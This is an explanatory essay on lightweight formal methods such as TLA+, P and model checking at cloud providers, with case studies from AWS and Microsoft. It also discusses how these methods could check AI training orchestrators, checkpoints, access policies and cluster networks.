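# Lightweight formal methods at cloud providers and their use for AI infrastructure

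## What are lightweight formal methods, and which parts of AI infrastructure could they check?

Lightweight formal methods are partial, automated checks of software against a specification, a precise statement of what a system may and may not do. Engineers run these checks as part of ordinary development, and they provide weaker assurance than a mathematical proof that the software is correct. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and, in narrower areas, Google use them on parts of their clouds, such as the protocols that keep data consistent across machines, the policies that decide who may read a file, and network configurations. The clusters used to train large AI models have much the same parts, so some of these checks may work there too.

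### Two processes and one counter

A small program can show how a test, a model check and a proof differ. A counter starts at 0. Two processes, A and B, each read it into a private copy, add one to the copy and write the result back. When both have finished, the counter should be 2. This is a standard teaching example. Learn TLA+, an online tutorial for Leslie Lamport's specification language, builds it up step by step, as does *Verification of concurrent programs*, a university lecture by Piterman and Schneider.

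The addition happens inside one process, where the other can't see it, so only the reads and writes matter. Each process reads before it writes, which leaves six possible orders (interleavings):

| Order of steps | Final value |
|---|---|
| A reads, A writes, B reads, B writes | 2 |
| B reads, B writes, A reads, A writes | 2 |
| A reads, B reads, A writes, B writes | 1 |
| A reads, B reads, B writes, A writes | 1 |
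| B reads, A reads, A writes, B writes | 1 |
| B reads, A reads, B writes, A writes | 1 |

In the last four orders, both processes read 0 before either writes. Both then write 1, so the counter goes up by only one. Programmers call this a lost update. It breaks an invariant, a condition that must hold in every state the system can reach. The invariant here is that if both processes have finished, the counter equals 2.

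A test runs the program and checks the final value. Four of the six orders give the wrong value, but a test will usually fail much less than two-thirds of the time, because the operating system picks the order and A will often finish before B starts. Piterman and Schneider warn their students that the final check sometimes holds and sometimes fails, and that a correct run doesn't guarantee that the next run on the same input will be correct.

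Model checking automatically searches the reachable states of a model for one that breaks a property. The engineer describes the two processes, and the tool takes every possible next step from the initial state until it finds no new states. The six orders pass through 30 states in total, 13 of them distinct. The example code for Stateright, a model checker for the programming language Rust, lists all 13 in a comment that Rust Digger reproduces. Exactly one of them breaks the invariant, and the tool prints a path to it: A reads 0, B reads 0, A writes 1, B writes 1. A concrete sequence of steps like this, or in other settings a concrete request, is called a counterexample. It is often the most useful output of a formal tool, because an engineer can follow it by hand. The usual repair is a lock, which a process must take before it reads and release after it writes. With the lock in place, the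 model in Learn TLA+ passes.

The number of possible orders rises from 90 with three processes to about 2.4 quadrillion with ten. The number of distinct states grows more slowly, but still exponentially, so engineers tend to check two or three processes and rely on design errors showing up at that size.

A proof covers every number of processes at once. For the locked counter, Piterman and Schneider first show that only one process at a time can be between its read and its write, then reason as if the processes ran one after another. For any number N of processes, the argument uses the invariant that the counter always equals the number of processes that have written so far (the Stateright example uses this stronger invariant too). Both numbers start at 0, and only a write changes either of them. A process writes while it holds the lock, and no other process can have written since it read,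 so its private copy still matches the counter. Its write therefore raises both numbers by one. The invariant therefore holds after every step, and once all N processes have finished, the counter equals N.

### What a clean result means

The invariant above is a safety property, which requires that nothing bad ever happens. A finite run is enough to show a violation. Learn TLA+ points out that if someone changes the program so that a process can loop forever doing nothing, the two processes may never both finish, in which case an invariant that constrains only the finished state holds trivially. Ruling this out requires a liveness property, which states that something good eventually happens, in this case that the counter reaches 2.

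Tests are weak at checking liveness, no matter how many one runs. Piterman and Schneider note that even if every process has been blocked for an hour, one can't be sure that they will stay blocked. For a finite model, a model checker can determine whether they could stay blocked forever, because an infinite run through finitely many states must revisit some of them, and the tool can search for that loop.

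Bertrand Meyer, a software engineering professor writing in Communications of the ACM, calls an analysis sound if it reports all errors and complete if it reports only real errors. For sufficiently interesting questions, Rice's theorem rules out an analysis that is both sound and complete for programs in general. Meyer thinks missed errors do more damage than false alarms, but he observes that programmers abandon a tool that raises too many false alarms. In the counter example, the test is unsound because it can miss the lost update. The model check is both sound and complete for two processes, which doesn't contradict the theorem because there are only 13 states and the checker can visit them all.

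But that verdict applies only to the model. Learn TLA+ first writes the increment as a single indivisible step, and that version passes the check even without a lock. If the real machine reads and writes separately, the result doesn't apply to the code. The model checker can't detect this mistake, because it is in the description the engineer supplied. Every method that works on a description of a system has this limitation. AWS partly addresses it with a tool called PObserve, which compares a running system's logs with the behaviour its formal specification allows.

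### What "lightweight" gives up and gains

The idea goes back at least to 1996, when Jackson and Wing argued in *Lightweight formal methods* that full verification was prohibitively expensive outside safety-critical work and that catching errors early was a more realistic goal. They proposed a deliberately partial approach. The specification language should be simple enough for a machine to analyse, the model should include only the details worth the effort of modelling, and the analysis should favour finding errors over finding proofs. A large system would then need several partial specifications, and they admitted that nobody understood well how to combine them. Ordinary testing can't show that a system has no bugs, but they thought its bigger flaw was that it so often misses bugs that are there, because it samples a minute share of the cases.

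Cloud engineers now tend to cite the definition that Bornholt, Joshi and colleagues gave in *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node* (2021). They checked ShardStore, storage software inside Amazon's S3 service, and by "lightweight" they mean a pragmatic way to check a production system while a full-time team keeps adding features to it. They put automation, ease of use and continual re-checking ahead of full verification, and they accept weaker guarantees. They acknowledge that a check that passes has only failed to find a bug. Engineers with no background in formal methods can run and extend the checks themselves. The checks also work on the real code, which narrows the gap described above.

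Full verification proves that an implementation meets its specification in every case that the specification covers. Bornholt and colleagues put its overhead in earlier storage projects at 3 to 10 times the size of the implementation, compared with 20% for their own models and test code. *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* (Brooker and Desai, 2025) reports that AWS does use proofs for critical security boundaries, such as authorization and the isolation between a customer's virtual machine and its host.

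Sources differ on whether model checking counts as lightweight. Brooker and Desai class it as a traditional formal method and reserve "lightweight" for techniques such as property-based testing, which runs code on many generated inputs and checks a stated property each time. Jackson and Wing had model checkers in mind from the start, and Bornholt and colleagues count one kind of model checking as lightweight. I think the sources suggest that the wider sense fits cloud practice better, because a team that model-checks its own design also accepts a partial check, covering only a small instance of a simplified system.

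### A frontier training system, part by part

Jackson and Wing advise against starting a specification before it is clear which risk it should reduce. An AI developer following this advice would go through the parts of a training system and ask what can go wrong in each.

The arithmetic happens on accelerators, chips such as Nvidia's GPUs. Meta used 16,384 GPUs for 54 days to pretrain the largest Llama 3 model, and hardware failed roughly every 2.78 hours on a cluster of about that size, according to Meta figures cited in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Developers split the model, the data or both across these chips, which exchange results on every training step, according to *FailBench* (2026), a benchmark of fault tolerance. One stalled machine can therefore hold up all the others.

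The training orchestrator is the software that places a job on machines, detects failures and restarts the job. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a 504-GPU cluster, places these tasks in a layer beneath the training framework. That layer also removes faulty machines from the pool. A restarted job resumes from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the run's state, and any work done since then is lost. Wan and colleagues mention intervals of 30 minutes or 100 steps between checkpoints. On 16,384 GPUs, a crash at the end of a 30-minute interval loses about 8,000 GPU-hours.

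An engineer could check how the orchestrator responds when chips fail, for instance that it never resumes from an older checkpoint than it has to. The counter's error could also occur here on a larger scale if two controllers both read that a job is dead before either has recorded a restart, and both start a replacement. Liveness matters as well. In three months of incidents at ByteDance, about one in ten was a hung job, which may write nothing to its logs until a timeout of 30 or 60 minutes expires.

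*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook-style guide, lists the contents of a checkpoint: the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), the optimizer's internal state, the state of the random-number generators and the step counter. It recommends that each process save its own piece in parallel to a fast local disk, and that a background copy then go to shared storage or to object storage, a service such as S3 that keeps data as named objects. A crash halfway through could leave one form of **corrupt checkpoint**, a mixture of pieces from two different steps. If the loading code accepts the mixture, training resumes from a state that never existed.

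A checkpoint contains the model's weights, so anyone who can read it can run the model. The weights are also easy to carry, since they can fit on a single ordinary disk. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) gives 758 GB for the final weights of the team's largest model. The team publishes everything, including 68 checkpoints of that model, but its account of the work shows how many jobs in any project need the weights. Each training stage starts from the previous stage's checkpoint, evaluation runs throughout, and further steps compress the model and prepare it for use. A company that keeps its weights secret would need to give read access to a principal (a user, role, account or service that can ask for access) for each of these jobs, and probably to some engineers and administrators too. An **unintended reader** is any other principal that the policies allow to read the checkpoint, perhaps because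 someone wrote a rule for log files broadly enough to cover checkpoints.

The cluster has more than one network. Fast links connect the accelerators, while checkpoints travel to and from remote storage over what Wan and colleagues call low-bandwidth frontend networks. Storage, monitoring and engineers' machines all need a connection to the cluster, and each connection adds configuration. An **unintended network path** is a route that the combined configuration permits but nobody meant to open.

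| Part | Failure | Property to check | Method that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training orchestrator | Lost work | A restart uses the newest complete checkpoint; a failed job eventually resumes | Model checking |
| Checkpoint storage | Corrupt checkpoint | After a crash at any moment, a restart finds a complete checkpoint from a single step | Property-based testing with simulated crashes |
| Access policies | Unintended reader | No principal outside a given list can read the weights | SMT solver |
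| Cluster network | Unintended network path | No route leads to or from a network outside a given list | Solver analysis of the configuration |

An SMT solver is a program that decides whether a logical formula over strings, numbers and bit vectors can be made true. Here, the formula describes a forbidden request. The pairings in the last column are inferences from how the methods work. AWS has published checks of its own storage and authorization software. The training system that Wan and colleagues describe instead relies on monitoring, diagnosis and code rollback while jobs run.

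None of the four rows covers hardware that computes wrong results without raising an error. Wan and colleagues report a faulty GPU that did this, and they needed more than eight hours of stress testing to find the machines responsible. Since the chips pool their results at every step, one bad value can spread to the whole model. The orchestrator and the storage can meet their specifications and still save a complete, consistent checkpoint that contains wrong values.

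## What have TLA+ and P found in cloud designs?

Engineers at AWS and Microsoft have used TLA+ and P to find design errors that could lose data, put two machines in charge at once or leave a service permanently stuck. Many of these errors cause harm only after a long series of unlucky events, so reviews and tests had missed them. Both languages describe a system's design, not its code, so the engineers also had to check whether the code matched the design.

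### Writing and checking a TLA+ model

Suppose several database machines must either all commit a transaction or all abort it. Each machine votes yes or no. A machine may commit only if all of them voted yes, and it may abort as soon as one has voted no. The core of a TLA+ model of this rule fits in a few lines:

```
VARIABLE state

Init == state = [n \in Nodes |-> "preparing"]

Vote(n) == /\ state[n] = "preparing"
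           /\ \E v \in {"yes", "no"} : state' = [state EXCEPT ![n] = v]

Commit(n) == /\ \A m \in Nodes : state[m] \in {"yes", "committed"}
             /\ state' = [state EXCEPT ![n] = "committed"]

Abort(n) == /\ \E m \in Nodes : state[m] \in {"no", "aborted"}
            /\ state' = [state EXCEPT ![n] = "aborted"]

Next == \E n \in Nodes : Vote(n) \/ Commit(n) \/ Abort(n)

Agreement == ~ \E m, n \in Nodes :
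                 state[m] = "committed" /\ state[n] = "aborted"
```

The symbol `/\` means "and", `\/` means "or", `~` means "not", `\A` means "for every" and `\E` means "there is some". The variable `state` holds one of five values for each machine, and `Init` sets them all to "preparing". `Vote`, `Commit` and `Abort` are actions, the kinds of step a machine can take. An action relates the value before a step, `state`, to the value after it, `state'`. `Commit(n)` requires that every machine has voted yes or already committed, and changes machine n to "committed" and nothing else. `Next`, the next-state relation, lets any machine take any step whose condition holds, in any order. `Agreement` is the invariant that no machine has committed while another has aborted.

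Howard, Kuppe and colleagues (2024) explain in *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* that a complete specification has the form Init ∧ □[Next]<sub>vars</sub> ∧ L. The system starts in a state that satisfies Init, and each later step either satisfies Next or leaves the variables unchanged. Allowing steps that change nothing lets an engineer later write a more detailed model, with extra internal steps, and check that it still follows the simple one. The optional L contains fairness conditions, which require certain actions to happen eventually. Without them, the machines above could stay in "preparing" forever.

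The engineer then gives the TLC model checker a concrete set of machines, say two. TLC starts from the initial state and tries every action for each machine, which gives four new states, because either machine can vote yes or no. It checks the invariant in each one, discards any state it has seen before and puts the rest in a queue. Then it takes the next state from the queue and repeats these steps until the queue is empty. Two machines with five values each have 25 combinations. TLC reaches 19 of them, which don't include the two that would break `Agreement`. Three machines give 71 reachable states, and ten give just over a million.

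Suppose the engineer mistakenly lets a machine commit once it has voted yes, without checking the others. TLC stops and prints a path of four steps: the first machine votes yes and commits, then the second votes no and aborts. TLC normally explores states in order of their distance from the start, so the path it prints is as short as possible, which makes it easier to read.

*TLA+-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of TLA+ specifications, warns of vacuity, where a model checker passes a specification that asserts nothing. If the engineer typed "abort" instead of "aborted" in `Agreement`, no state could violate it, and TLC would pass even the faulty commit rule. A simple precaution is to break the design on purpose and check that TLC reports an error. As with the counter, only a proof covers every number of machines. The TLA+ Proof System can check such a proof, according to *TLAPS-Bench* (2026),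 a benchmark of TLA+ proofs.

### Ten systems at Amazon

AWS engineers began using TLA+ in 2011. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2015) reported that AWS had applied it to ten large systems. Lamport's *Abridged Version of Amazon Paper* says the number had reached 14 by the time the article was printed. The 2015 article gives details of six components in the storage service S3, the database DynamoDB, the virtual-disk service EBS and an internal lock manager. Some of the models use PlusCal, a companion language that looks more like ordinary code and translates automatically into TLA+.

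| Component | Lines | Result |
|---|---|---|
| S3: low-level network algorithm | 804 (PlusCal) | Two bugs, then more in proposed optimizations |
| S3: background redistribution of data | 645 (PlusCal) | One bug, then another in the first proposed fix |
| DynamoDB: replication and group membership | 939 (TLA+) | Three bugs, with traces of up to 35 steps |
| EBS: volume management | 102 (PlusCal) | Three bugs |
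| Lock manager: lock-free data structure | 223 (PlusCal) | More confidence in the design, but a missed liveness bug |
| Lock manager: replication and reconfiguration | 318 (TLA+) | One bug; confirmed an aggressive optimization |

Tim Rath, who created DynamoDB's replication mechanism, had already tested it on a simulated network that lost, duplicated and reordered messages. He had also found several bugs by writing informal proofs. He then learned TLA+ and wrote a specification in a couple of weeks, and the team ran TLC on ten servers with eight cores each. TLC found that the design could lose data if a particular sequence of failures and recovery steps interleaved with other processing, and the shortest path to the error had 35 steps.

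Testers would probably not have hit that path. As with the counter, there are far more possible orders of events than distinct states, and TLC needs to expand each state only once. The team considers such an error probable enough to matter, because AWS engineers have seen many combinations of events at least as complicated in production.

Engineers from entry level to principal got useful results within two to three weeks of starting to learn TLA+, some of them working in the evenings and at weekends. They kept using the models after launch. When someone proposed removing a lock or relaxing the order of messages, they changed the model first and checked it with TLC. Newcombe and colleagues think this gave them the confidence to make optimizations they wouldn't otherwise have tried.

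Six AWS employees wrote the article, and they had no control group of similar teams that spent the same weeks on more testing or review. Rath is convinced that additional conventional work would not have found the 35-step bug. He is probably right, but he is relying on judgement rather than measurement. The closest the article comes to a comparison is the case of Bogdan Munteanu, an S3 engineer whose first specification covered an algorithm with a bug the team already knew about. Several reviews had missed the bug, and it had surfaced only after months of testing. Munteanu spent two weeks learning TLA+ and writing the model, and TLC then found the bug in seconds. It also showed that the fix the team had designed and reviewed didn't work. The comparison somewhat favours TLA+, because Munteanu knew which part of the system to model. The failure of the fix is better evidence, because nobody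 expected it.

In another case, two engineers independently specified the same algorithm in very different styles, and both found the same critical bug. That suggests the result doesn't depend much on who writes the model.

Newcombe and colleagues acknowledge limits of the method. The missed bug in the lock manager was a liveness bug, and TLC had not been set to check liveness. They knew of no feasible way to predict the sustained slowdowns, now called metastable failures, that can cripple a large service even when its logic is correct. When other colleagues asked how they knew that the code correctly implemented the checked design, they answered that they didn't.

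### Why AWS added P

Ten years later, Brooker, who co-wrote that article, was less positive about how easy TLA+ is to learn. He and Desai write that as formal methods spread beyond the first teams, many engineers struggled to become productive in TLA+, apparently because it looks more like mathematics than like the programming languages they knew. The two accounts are compatible if the early users, some of whom had taught themselves, were unusually keen.

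AWS has developed P since 2019 because it wanted a language closer to the way its engineers already thought about services. P came from Microsoft, where the Windows 8 team used it to build and check USB drivers, according to *Case Studies* by p-org, the project that maintains P.

In the TLA+ model above, every machine can read every other machine's vote immediately, whereas real machines receive votes in messages. A TLA+ engineer can add a variable that holds the messages in transit, but messages are built into P. The usual P model of a commit protocol has a coordinator and several participants, each a state machine with its own queue of incoming events. The coordinator sends every participant a prepare request and enters a waiting state. Each vote that arrives triggers code in that state, and when the coordinator has all the votes, it leaves that state and announces the decision.

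The engineer writes the property as another state machine, a monitor that observes chosen events and checks that they follow the rules. Here the monitor could record every vote and raise an error if the coordinator announced a commit after a participant had voted no. Finally, a test driver sets the configuration, such as one client, one coordinator and three participants. The checker then explores different orders of events, looking for an execution that makes the monitor raise an error.

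Sending a message in P always succeeds, and each queue keeps its events in order. p-org's *P Semantics* therefore warns that anyone who cares about lost messages has to model the loss explicitly. A team that forgets would be checking its protocol only on a network that never loses messages.

P's checker covers only the configurations in the test drivers. In 2025 or later, P gained a second tool that can prove a property for every configuration if the engineer supplies a suitable inductive invariant, a condition that every possible event preserves. p-org's *Announcing the New Verification Backend for P* reports that AWS used this tool to verify an industrial commit protocol for a database split across many groups of machines. The announcement describes the protocol's main features but doesn't include the proof.

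### S3 and Aurora

For its first 14 years, S3 could occasionally return an old version of an object just after someone wrote a new one. S3 keeps information about each object in a cache, and a write could pass through one part of the cache while a read went to another. In December 2020, AWS changed S3 so that a read always reflects the writes that finished before it began.

*Diving Deep on S3 Consistency* (2021), a post on All Things Distributed, the blog of Amazon's chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, describes the design. A new component, the witness, receives a notification whenever an object changes. Before answering a read, the cache uses the witness to check whether its copy is stale. If it is, S3 discards the copy and reads from permanent storage. This is hard to get right while many clients read, write and delete the same object, and an error could make the object flicker between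 its old and new values. S3 was serving tens of millions of requests per second. Even at ten million, an error that occurs once in a billion requests would occur about every 100 seconds.

The S3 team modelled the core protocols in P. Brooker and Desai say that this eliminated several design bugs early and let the team validate risky optimizations, but they don't describe the bugs. It is hard to tell how much P contributed, because AWS also used integration tests, mathematical proofs of the cache algorithm and checks on runnable code. Vogels says that all this verification took more work than the implementation. The evidence also comes from people close to the project, since Desai worked on S3's strong consistency, according to his speaker biography for the Strange Loop conference.

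When AWS engineers modelled a key commit protocol for Aurora, Amazon's relational database, in P and TLA+, they found a way to cut a distributed commit from 2 network round trips to 1.5 without giving up any safety property. A commit now waits for three messages in sequence instead of four. Brooker and Desai credit both writing the protocol down precisely and being able to check a bold change before building it.

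### Checking production logs against the model

AWS service teams kept raising an objection that Newcombe and colleagues had also heard, that customers use the implementation, not the design. AWS built PObserve in 2023 to address this. p-org's *PObserve* explains that the engineer supplies a parser that turns a service's logs into timestamped events. PObserve sorts the events from all the machines into a single sequence and passes each one to the monitors that watch for it. These can be the same monitors the team used to check the design. If a coordinator in production announced a commit after a participant had voted no, the monitor from the earlier example would report a violation.

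p-org says that PObserve needs no extra instrumentation, but that can only be true if the logs already record the events that matter. PObserve also depends on the timestamps, because clocks that disagree could put two events in the wrong order. And it can judge only what has actually happened. If the dangerous sequence of 35 steps hasn't occurred yet, the logs can't reveal it. Brooker and Desai don't say how many bugs PObserve has found.

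### What Cosmos DB promises its users

Microsoft's database Cosmos DB keeps copies of data around the world and lets customers choose among five levels of consistency. Hackett, Rowe and Kuppe (2022), in *Understanding Inconsistency in Azure Cosmos DB with TLA+*, modelled what a customer's program can observe and ignored how the servers produce it. Their model has 390 lines and four variables: a log of all writes, a mark for how much of the log every replica has, another for how much a majority has, and a counter of fail-overs. One action advances the marks. Another represents data loss by deleting writes that have not yet reached a majority. The work took two person-months.

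The model contradicted Microsoft's public documentation, which said that reads at the "consistent prefix" level never see writes out of order. With five replicas, a client might write A and then B. Each write succeeds once three replicas have it, so A might go to replicas 1, 2 and 3, and B to replicas 1, 4 and 5. The client could then read B from replica 5 and, after that, A from replica 2. For single reads and writes, the level was no stronger than "eventual consistency", the weakest on offer, and Microsoft rewrote the description. Hackett and colleagues also questioned a long list of guarantees that supposedly varied by region. Microsoft agreed with them about single reads and writes but kept the list, because the levels do differ for transactions, which the model leaves out.

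They then used the model to explain an outage in another Azure service. The outage affected thousands of subscriptions over 28 days, and a customer discovered it after 26. One server wrote the details of a task to Cosmos DB and told a second server to carry it out, but the second server couldn't find the details. The original postmortem attributed the outage to a change of region that had increased latency. In the model, the same failure appears regardless of region. The database was using session consistency, which guarantees that a program can read its own writes only if it presents a token from the session that made them. The two servers never shared a token. The service had always had this bug, and the extra latency exposed it. When Hackett and colleagues passed the token from the first server to the second in the model, the error disappeared. The postmortem's author agreed that the explanation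 made sense. But a model written before launch would have helped only if someone had thought to include the session tokens.

No tool connects this model to the code of Cosmos DB, so an error in the model could go unnoticed. An early draft wrongly treated every strongly consistent write as taking effect all at once. Rowe, a Cosmos DB engineer, pointed out that reads that are not strongly consistent can see such a write before it finishes. Correcting the model took two or three days.

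### Tying traces to a model at Microsoft

The Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF) is Microsoft's open-source platform for services whose users don't trust the machines' operators. It underlies Azure Confidential Ledger, a tamper-proof record. CCF's nodes agree on a shared log using a modified version of the published Raft algorithm. In Raft, the nodes elect one leader for each numbered term. The leader copies new entries to its followers, and an entry becomes permanent, or "committed", once a majority of nodes has it. Production systems often have to alter such algorithms, as Google's engineers found when they built the Chubby lock service, and the published proofs don't cover the altered versions.

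Howard and colleagues wrote a TLA+ specification of CCF's version and used trace validation to compare it with the C++ code. They added 15 log statements to the code and recorded traces of test runs in which all the nodes shared a clock. They then wrote a second specification that reuses the actions of the first but allows an action only if it matches the next line of the trace. TLC searches for a sequence of allowed steps that matches the whole trace. If none exists, the code has done something the model forbids, the logging is faulty, or the model is wrong.

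The trace doesn't have to record everything. It omits lost messages, for instance, so TLC allows for the network losing some between any two lines. This flexibility initially made the search slow, because TLC explored every possible explanation of a trace when one was enough. The team then added a depth-first search. For another of their specifications, this cut the time to check one trace from about an hour to less than a second.

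The team lists six serious bugs in the consensus protocol, five that could break safety and one that could break liveness.

| What the code did wrong | How the team found it |
|---|---|
| Counted election votes across the old and new groups of nodes combined | 48 hours of exhaustive model checking on 128 cores |
| Let a leader commit entries from earlier terms too soon | Comparing the code with the specification |
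| Could advance the commit point after a follower's rejection | Trace validation, then simulation |
| Let a follower delete committed entries | Investigating traces that failed validation |
| Confirmed entries that a follower might not really share | Trace validation while fixing the previous bug |
| Let a retiring node stop responding too early | Simulation, after making the model more realistic |

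The vote-counting error shows how such bugs stay hidden. If an administrator replaces nodes 1, 2 and 3 with nodes 3 to 7, a leader should need a majority of each group during the change. The code required only a majority of all seven nodes, so nodes 4, 5, 6 and 7 could elect a leader by themselves. Nodes 1 and 2 could elect another leader in the same term if they hadn't yet received the change. CCF's operators happened to add and remove nodes one at a time, which made this impossible, and the bug never caused harm in production.

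In the third case, trace validation showed that when a follower rejected an entry, the code could lower a number that the specification kept fixed. The team changed one line of the specification to match the code. Simulation then found a 34-state counterexample that violated one of the main safety properties. An engineer turned it into a 150-line test, which confirmed that the real code had the bug.

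The team's ordinary tests had been triggering the fourth bug all along, but their assertions were too weak to detect it, whereas trace validation compares every step with the model. The first fix for the second bug passed every test and went into the codebase, but months later simulation showed that it violated safety too.

The first version of trace validation took about two engineer-months, and applying it to a simpler specification later took about a week. The main specification has 1,134 lines, compared with 2,174 for the part of the code it describes, so an accurate model of a complicated protocol isn't necessarily small. Exhaustive checking was too slow to run on every code change, so the team uses simulation for that. Simulation explores as many random behaviours as it can within a time limit, but doesn't guarantee that it visits every state. Unlike PObserve, the tracing runs only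 in tests, because production builds leave out the extra logging. *Specula* (2026), which generates TLA+ specifications automatically and also uses traces to tie them to code, has found 249 bugs, and developers have confirmed 68 of the 89 it reported.

CCF's code, specifications and bug reports are public, so outsiders can check this record more closely than Amazon's. But it is still a team's account of its own work, without a control group. Howard and colleagues were surprised by how many of the bugs someone first spotted while writing the specification or aligning it with the code, before any tool had run. P's developers similarly say in p-org's *Formal Modeling and Analysis of Distributed Systems* that writing specifications can eliminate a large fraction of bugs. The missing comparison matters because a few weeks of equally careful reading, with no formal language, might have caught some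 of the same errors. Reading would have worked less well for bugs that appear only after a long series of events. The CCF engineers sometimes suspected a piece of code but needed the model checker because they couldn't work out on a whiteboard whether several reconfigurations and failures in a row would actually break it.

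## Can model checking find errors in training orchestration?

Model checking can probably find errors in how a training orchestrator coordinates its machines, because the orchestrator depends on the same kinds of protocols that AWS and Microsoft engineers have checked in other systems. The evidence is indirect. Researchers have model-checked cluster managers and proved parts of them correct, but searches found no published model of a training orchestrator.

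### What an orchestrator has to get right

An orchestrator has to detect that a worker has failed and get the remaining workers to agree on which workers are still active. It should publish a checkpoint only when every worker's piece is complete. After a failure, it has to restart the job from that checkpoint and feed it training data without skipping or repeating any.

Detecting a failed machine is hard because the orchestrator can't easily tell it from a slow one. The orchestrator that Wan and colleagues describe exchanges heartbeats, regular "still alive" messages, with an agent in each job. If a heartbeat doesn't arrive, the sender may have crashed or the message may be late. An orchestrator that wrongly assumes a crash will replace a machine that is still running.

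The machines in a training job can agree on membership most simply if they all stop. According to *ElasWave* (2025), mainstream tools mostly handle a change of membership by restarting the job from a checkpoint or from state saved within the process. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a design at Meta that lets healthy machines keep running. It divides the cluster into replicas, groups of thousands of GPUs that each hold a copy of the model and train on different data. After each step, the replicas add up their gradients (the changes that their data suggest for the weights) so that all the copies stay identical. When a failed replica recovers, it fetches a checkpoint from its peers during a step and contributes zeros to that step's sum. It then applies the same total as the others and finishes the step with the same weights.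 The replicas have to agree on which of them took part, because if one added up four contributions and another only three, their copies of the model would diverge.

These procedures run often. The table converts recent reports into rough daily rates, assuming that Meta's servers hold eight GPUs each.

| Job | GPUs | Reported interruptions | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, dense model (Wan and colleagues) | 9,600 | 175 in three months, 20 of them planned changes | 2 |
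| ByteDance, mixture-of-experts model (Wan and colleagues) | 9,600 | 125 in one month, 31 of them planned changes | 4 |
| Meta, recurring job (Salpekar and colleagues) | about 32,000 | 2.3 per 1,000 servers per day | 9 |
| Meta, largest scale (Salpekar and colleagues) | about 100,000 | one every 18 minutes | 80 |

*Checkmate* (2025) reports 419 failures in Meta's older Llama 3 run, or about eight a day. Cluster size alone doesn't explain the failure rate in the table's last row, because at the per-server failure rate of the 32,000-GPU job, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would fail about every 50 minutes.

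Model checking can't prevent the causes of most of these interruptions. On the 32,000-GPU job, 78% were related to hardware, and Salpekar and colleagues attribute only 7% to software bugs. But engineers can use a model to check how the system recovers from them. At 80 interruptions a day, an error that affects one recovery in 10,000 would occur about every four months.

Faster recovery also makes the protocols more complicated. Restarting all 100,000 GPUs took up to 10 minutes, which left 8 of every 18 minutes for training. Meta's replica design cut the stall to 3 minutes and raised the share of time spent training from 44% to 80%, but it needs rules for machines that leave and rejoin while training continues.

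### Google's ads controller

Google has published a simpler protocol that it uses to train advertising models. *Scalable Machine Learning Training Infrastructure for Online Ads Recommendation and Auction Scoring* (Kurian, Sardashti and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller that divides training into epochs, periods of perhaps an hour. During an epoch, workers ask the controller for groups of training events, such as ad clicks. When the epoch ends, the controller makes every component finish its outstanding work and stop, and only then writes a checkpoint.

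If any component fails during the epoch, the controller writes no checkpoint. The next epoch starts from the last good checkpoint and trains again on the failed epoch's data. Kurian and colleagues conclude that the model trains on every event exactly once. The machines may process some events twice, but the restart discards all weight updates made since the last checkpoint.

Draining makes the protocol much easier to reason about because no event is half-processed when the controller writes a checkpoint. The drawbacks are a pause at the end of every epoch and the risk that a late failure wastes most of an hour's work. The exactly-once claim also requires the new weights and the record of which events they include to take effect together. If the controller crashed after publishing only one of them, the next epoch would skip or repeat events. A model of this protocol should therefore let the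 controller itself crash between any two writes.

### A coordinator that wakes up late

Suppose a training job has a coordinator that publishes checkpoints. When every worker has saved its part of a checkpoint, the coordinator updates a record called LATEST, which names the checkpoint to use after a failure. Step 100 has been durably saved, but coordinator A stalls just before updating LATEST. Its heartbeats stop, so the orchestrator appoints coordinator B while the workers keep training. B saves step 200 and sets LATEST to 200. A cleanup process then deletes every checkpoint older than LATEST, including step 100. When A resumes, it sets LATEST to 100, so the record now names a deleted checkpoint.

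The invariant is that LATEST always names a complete checkpoint that still exists. In TLA+, this is `latest \in saved`. The trace looks like this:

| Step | Action | LATEST | Checkpoints in storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Initial state | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | A saves step 100 | 0 | 0, 100 |
| 2 | B replaces A | 0 | 0, 100 |
| 3 | B saves step 200 | 0 | 0, 100, 200 |
| 4 | B sets LATEST to 200 | 200 | 0, 100, 200 |
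| 5 | The cleaner deletes older checkpoints | 200 | 200 |
| 6 | A sets LATEST to 100 | **100** | 200 |

The model doesn't need an action for the stall, because the checker also tries the orders in which A's last action comes after everyone else's. Only one of the model's 23 reachable states breaks the invariant, and no shorter path leads to it.

If the workers crash at this point, the restart looks for the step 100 checkpoint and finds nothing. The step 200 checkpoint is intact, so an engineer could repair the record by hand. B's next checkpoint would overwrite the bad value, so the error does harm only if a failure happens before then. An outage of Amazon's DynamoDB in October 2025 followed a similar pattern.

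If the cleaner hasn't run yet when A wakes up, the invariant still holds, because step 100 still exists. But LATEST has moved backwards, and a restart would discard 100 steps of work without an error message. Checking a second property, that LATEST never decreases, catches this error, because the model violates that property after five model steps.

The usual repair gives each coordinator a number, also called an epoch (unrelated to Google's training periods), that is higher than those of all its predecessors. Here A has epoch 1 and B has epoch 2. LATEST stores the epoch along with the step, and the storage service applies a conditional write:

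```
accept (epoch, step) only if epoch >= LATEST.epoch
```

After step 4 of the trace, LATEST holds epoch 2 and step 200. At step 6, A sends epoch 1 and step 100. Because 1 is less than 2, the storage service rejects the write, and LATEST still points to step 200, which exists. With this change, the model has 20 reachable states, and both properties hold in all of them.

The storage service has to compare the epochs and write in a single step. If A read LATEST, compared the epochs itself and then wrote, it could stall between the comparison and the write, and the original error would return in a seven-step trace. A lease, which gives a coordinator authority for a limited time, has the same gap if the storage service doesn't check it, because A could stall between confirming that its lease was valid and writing.

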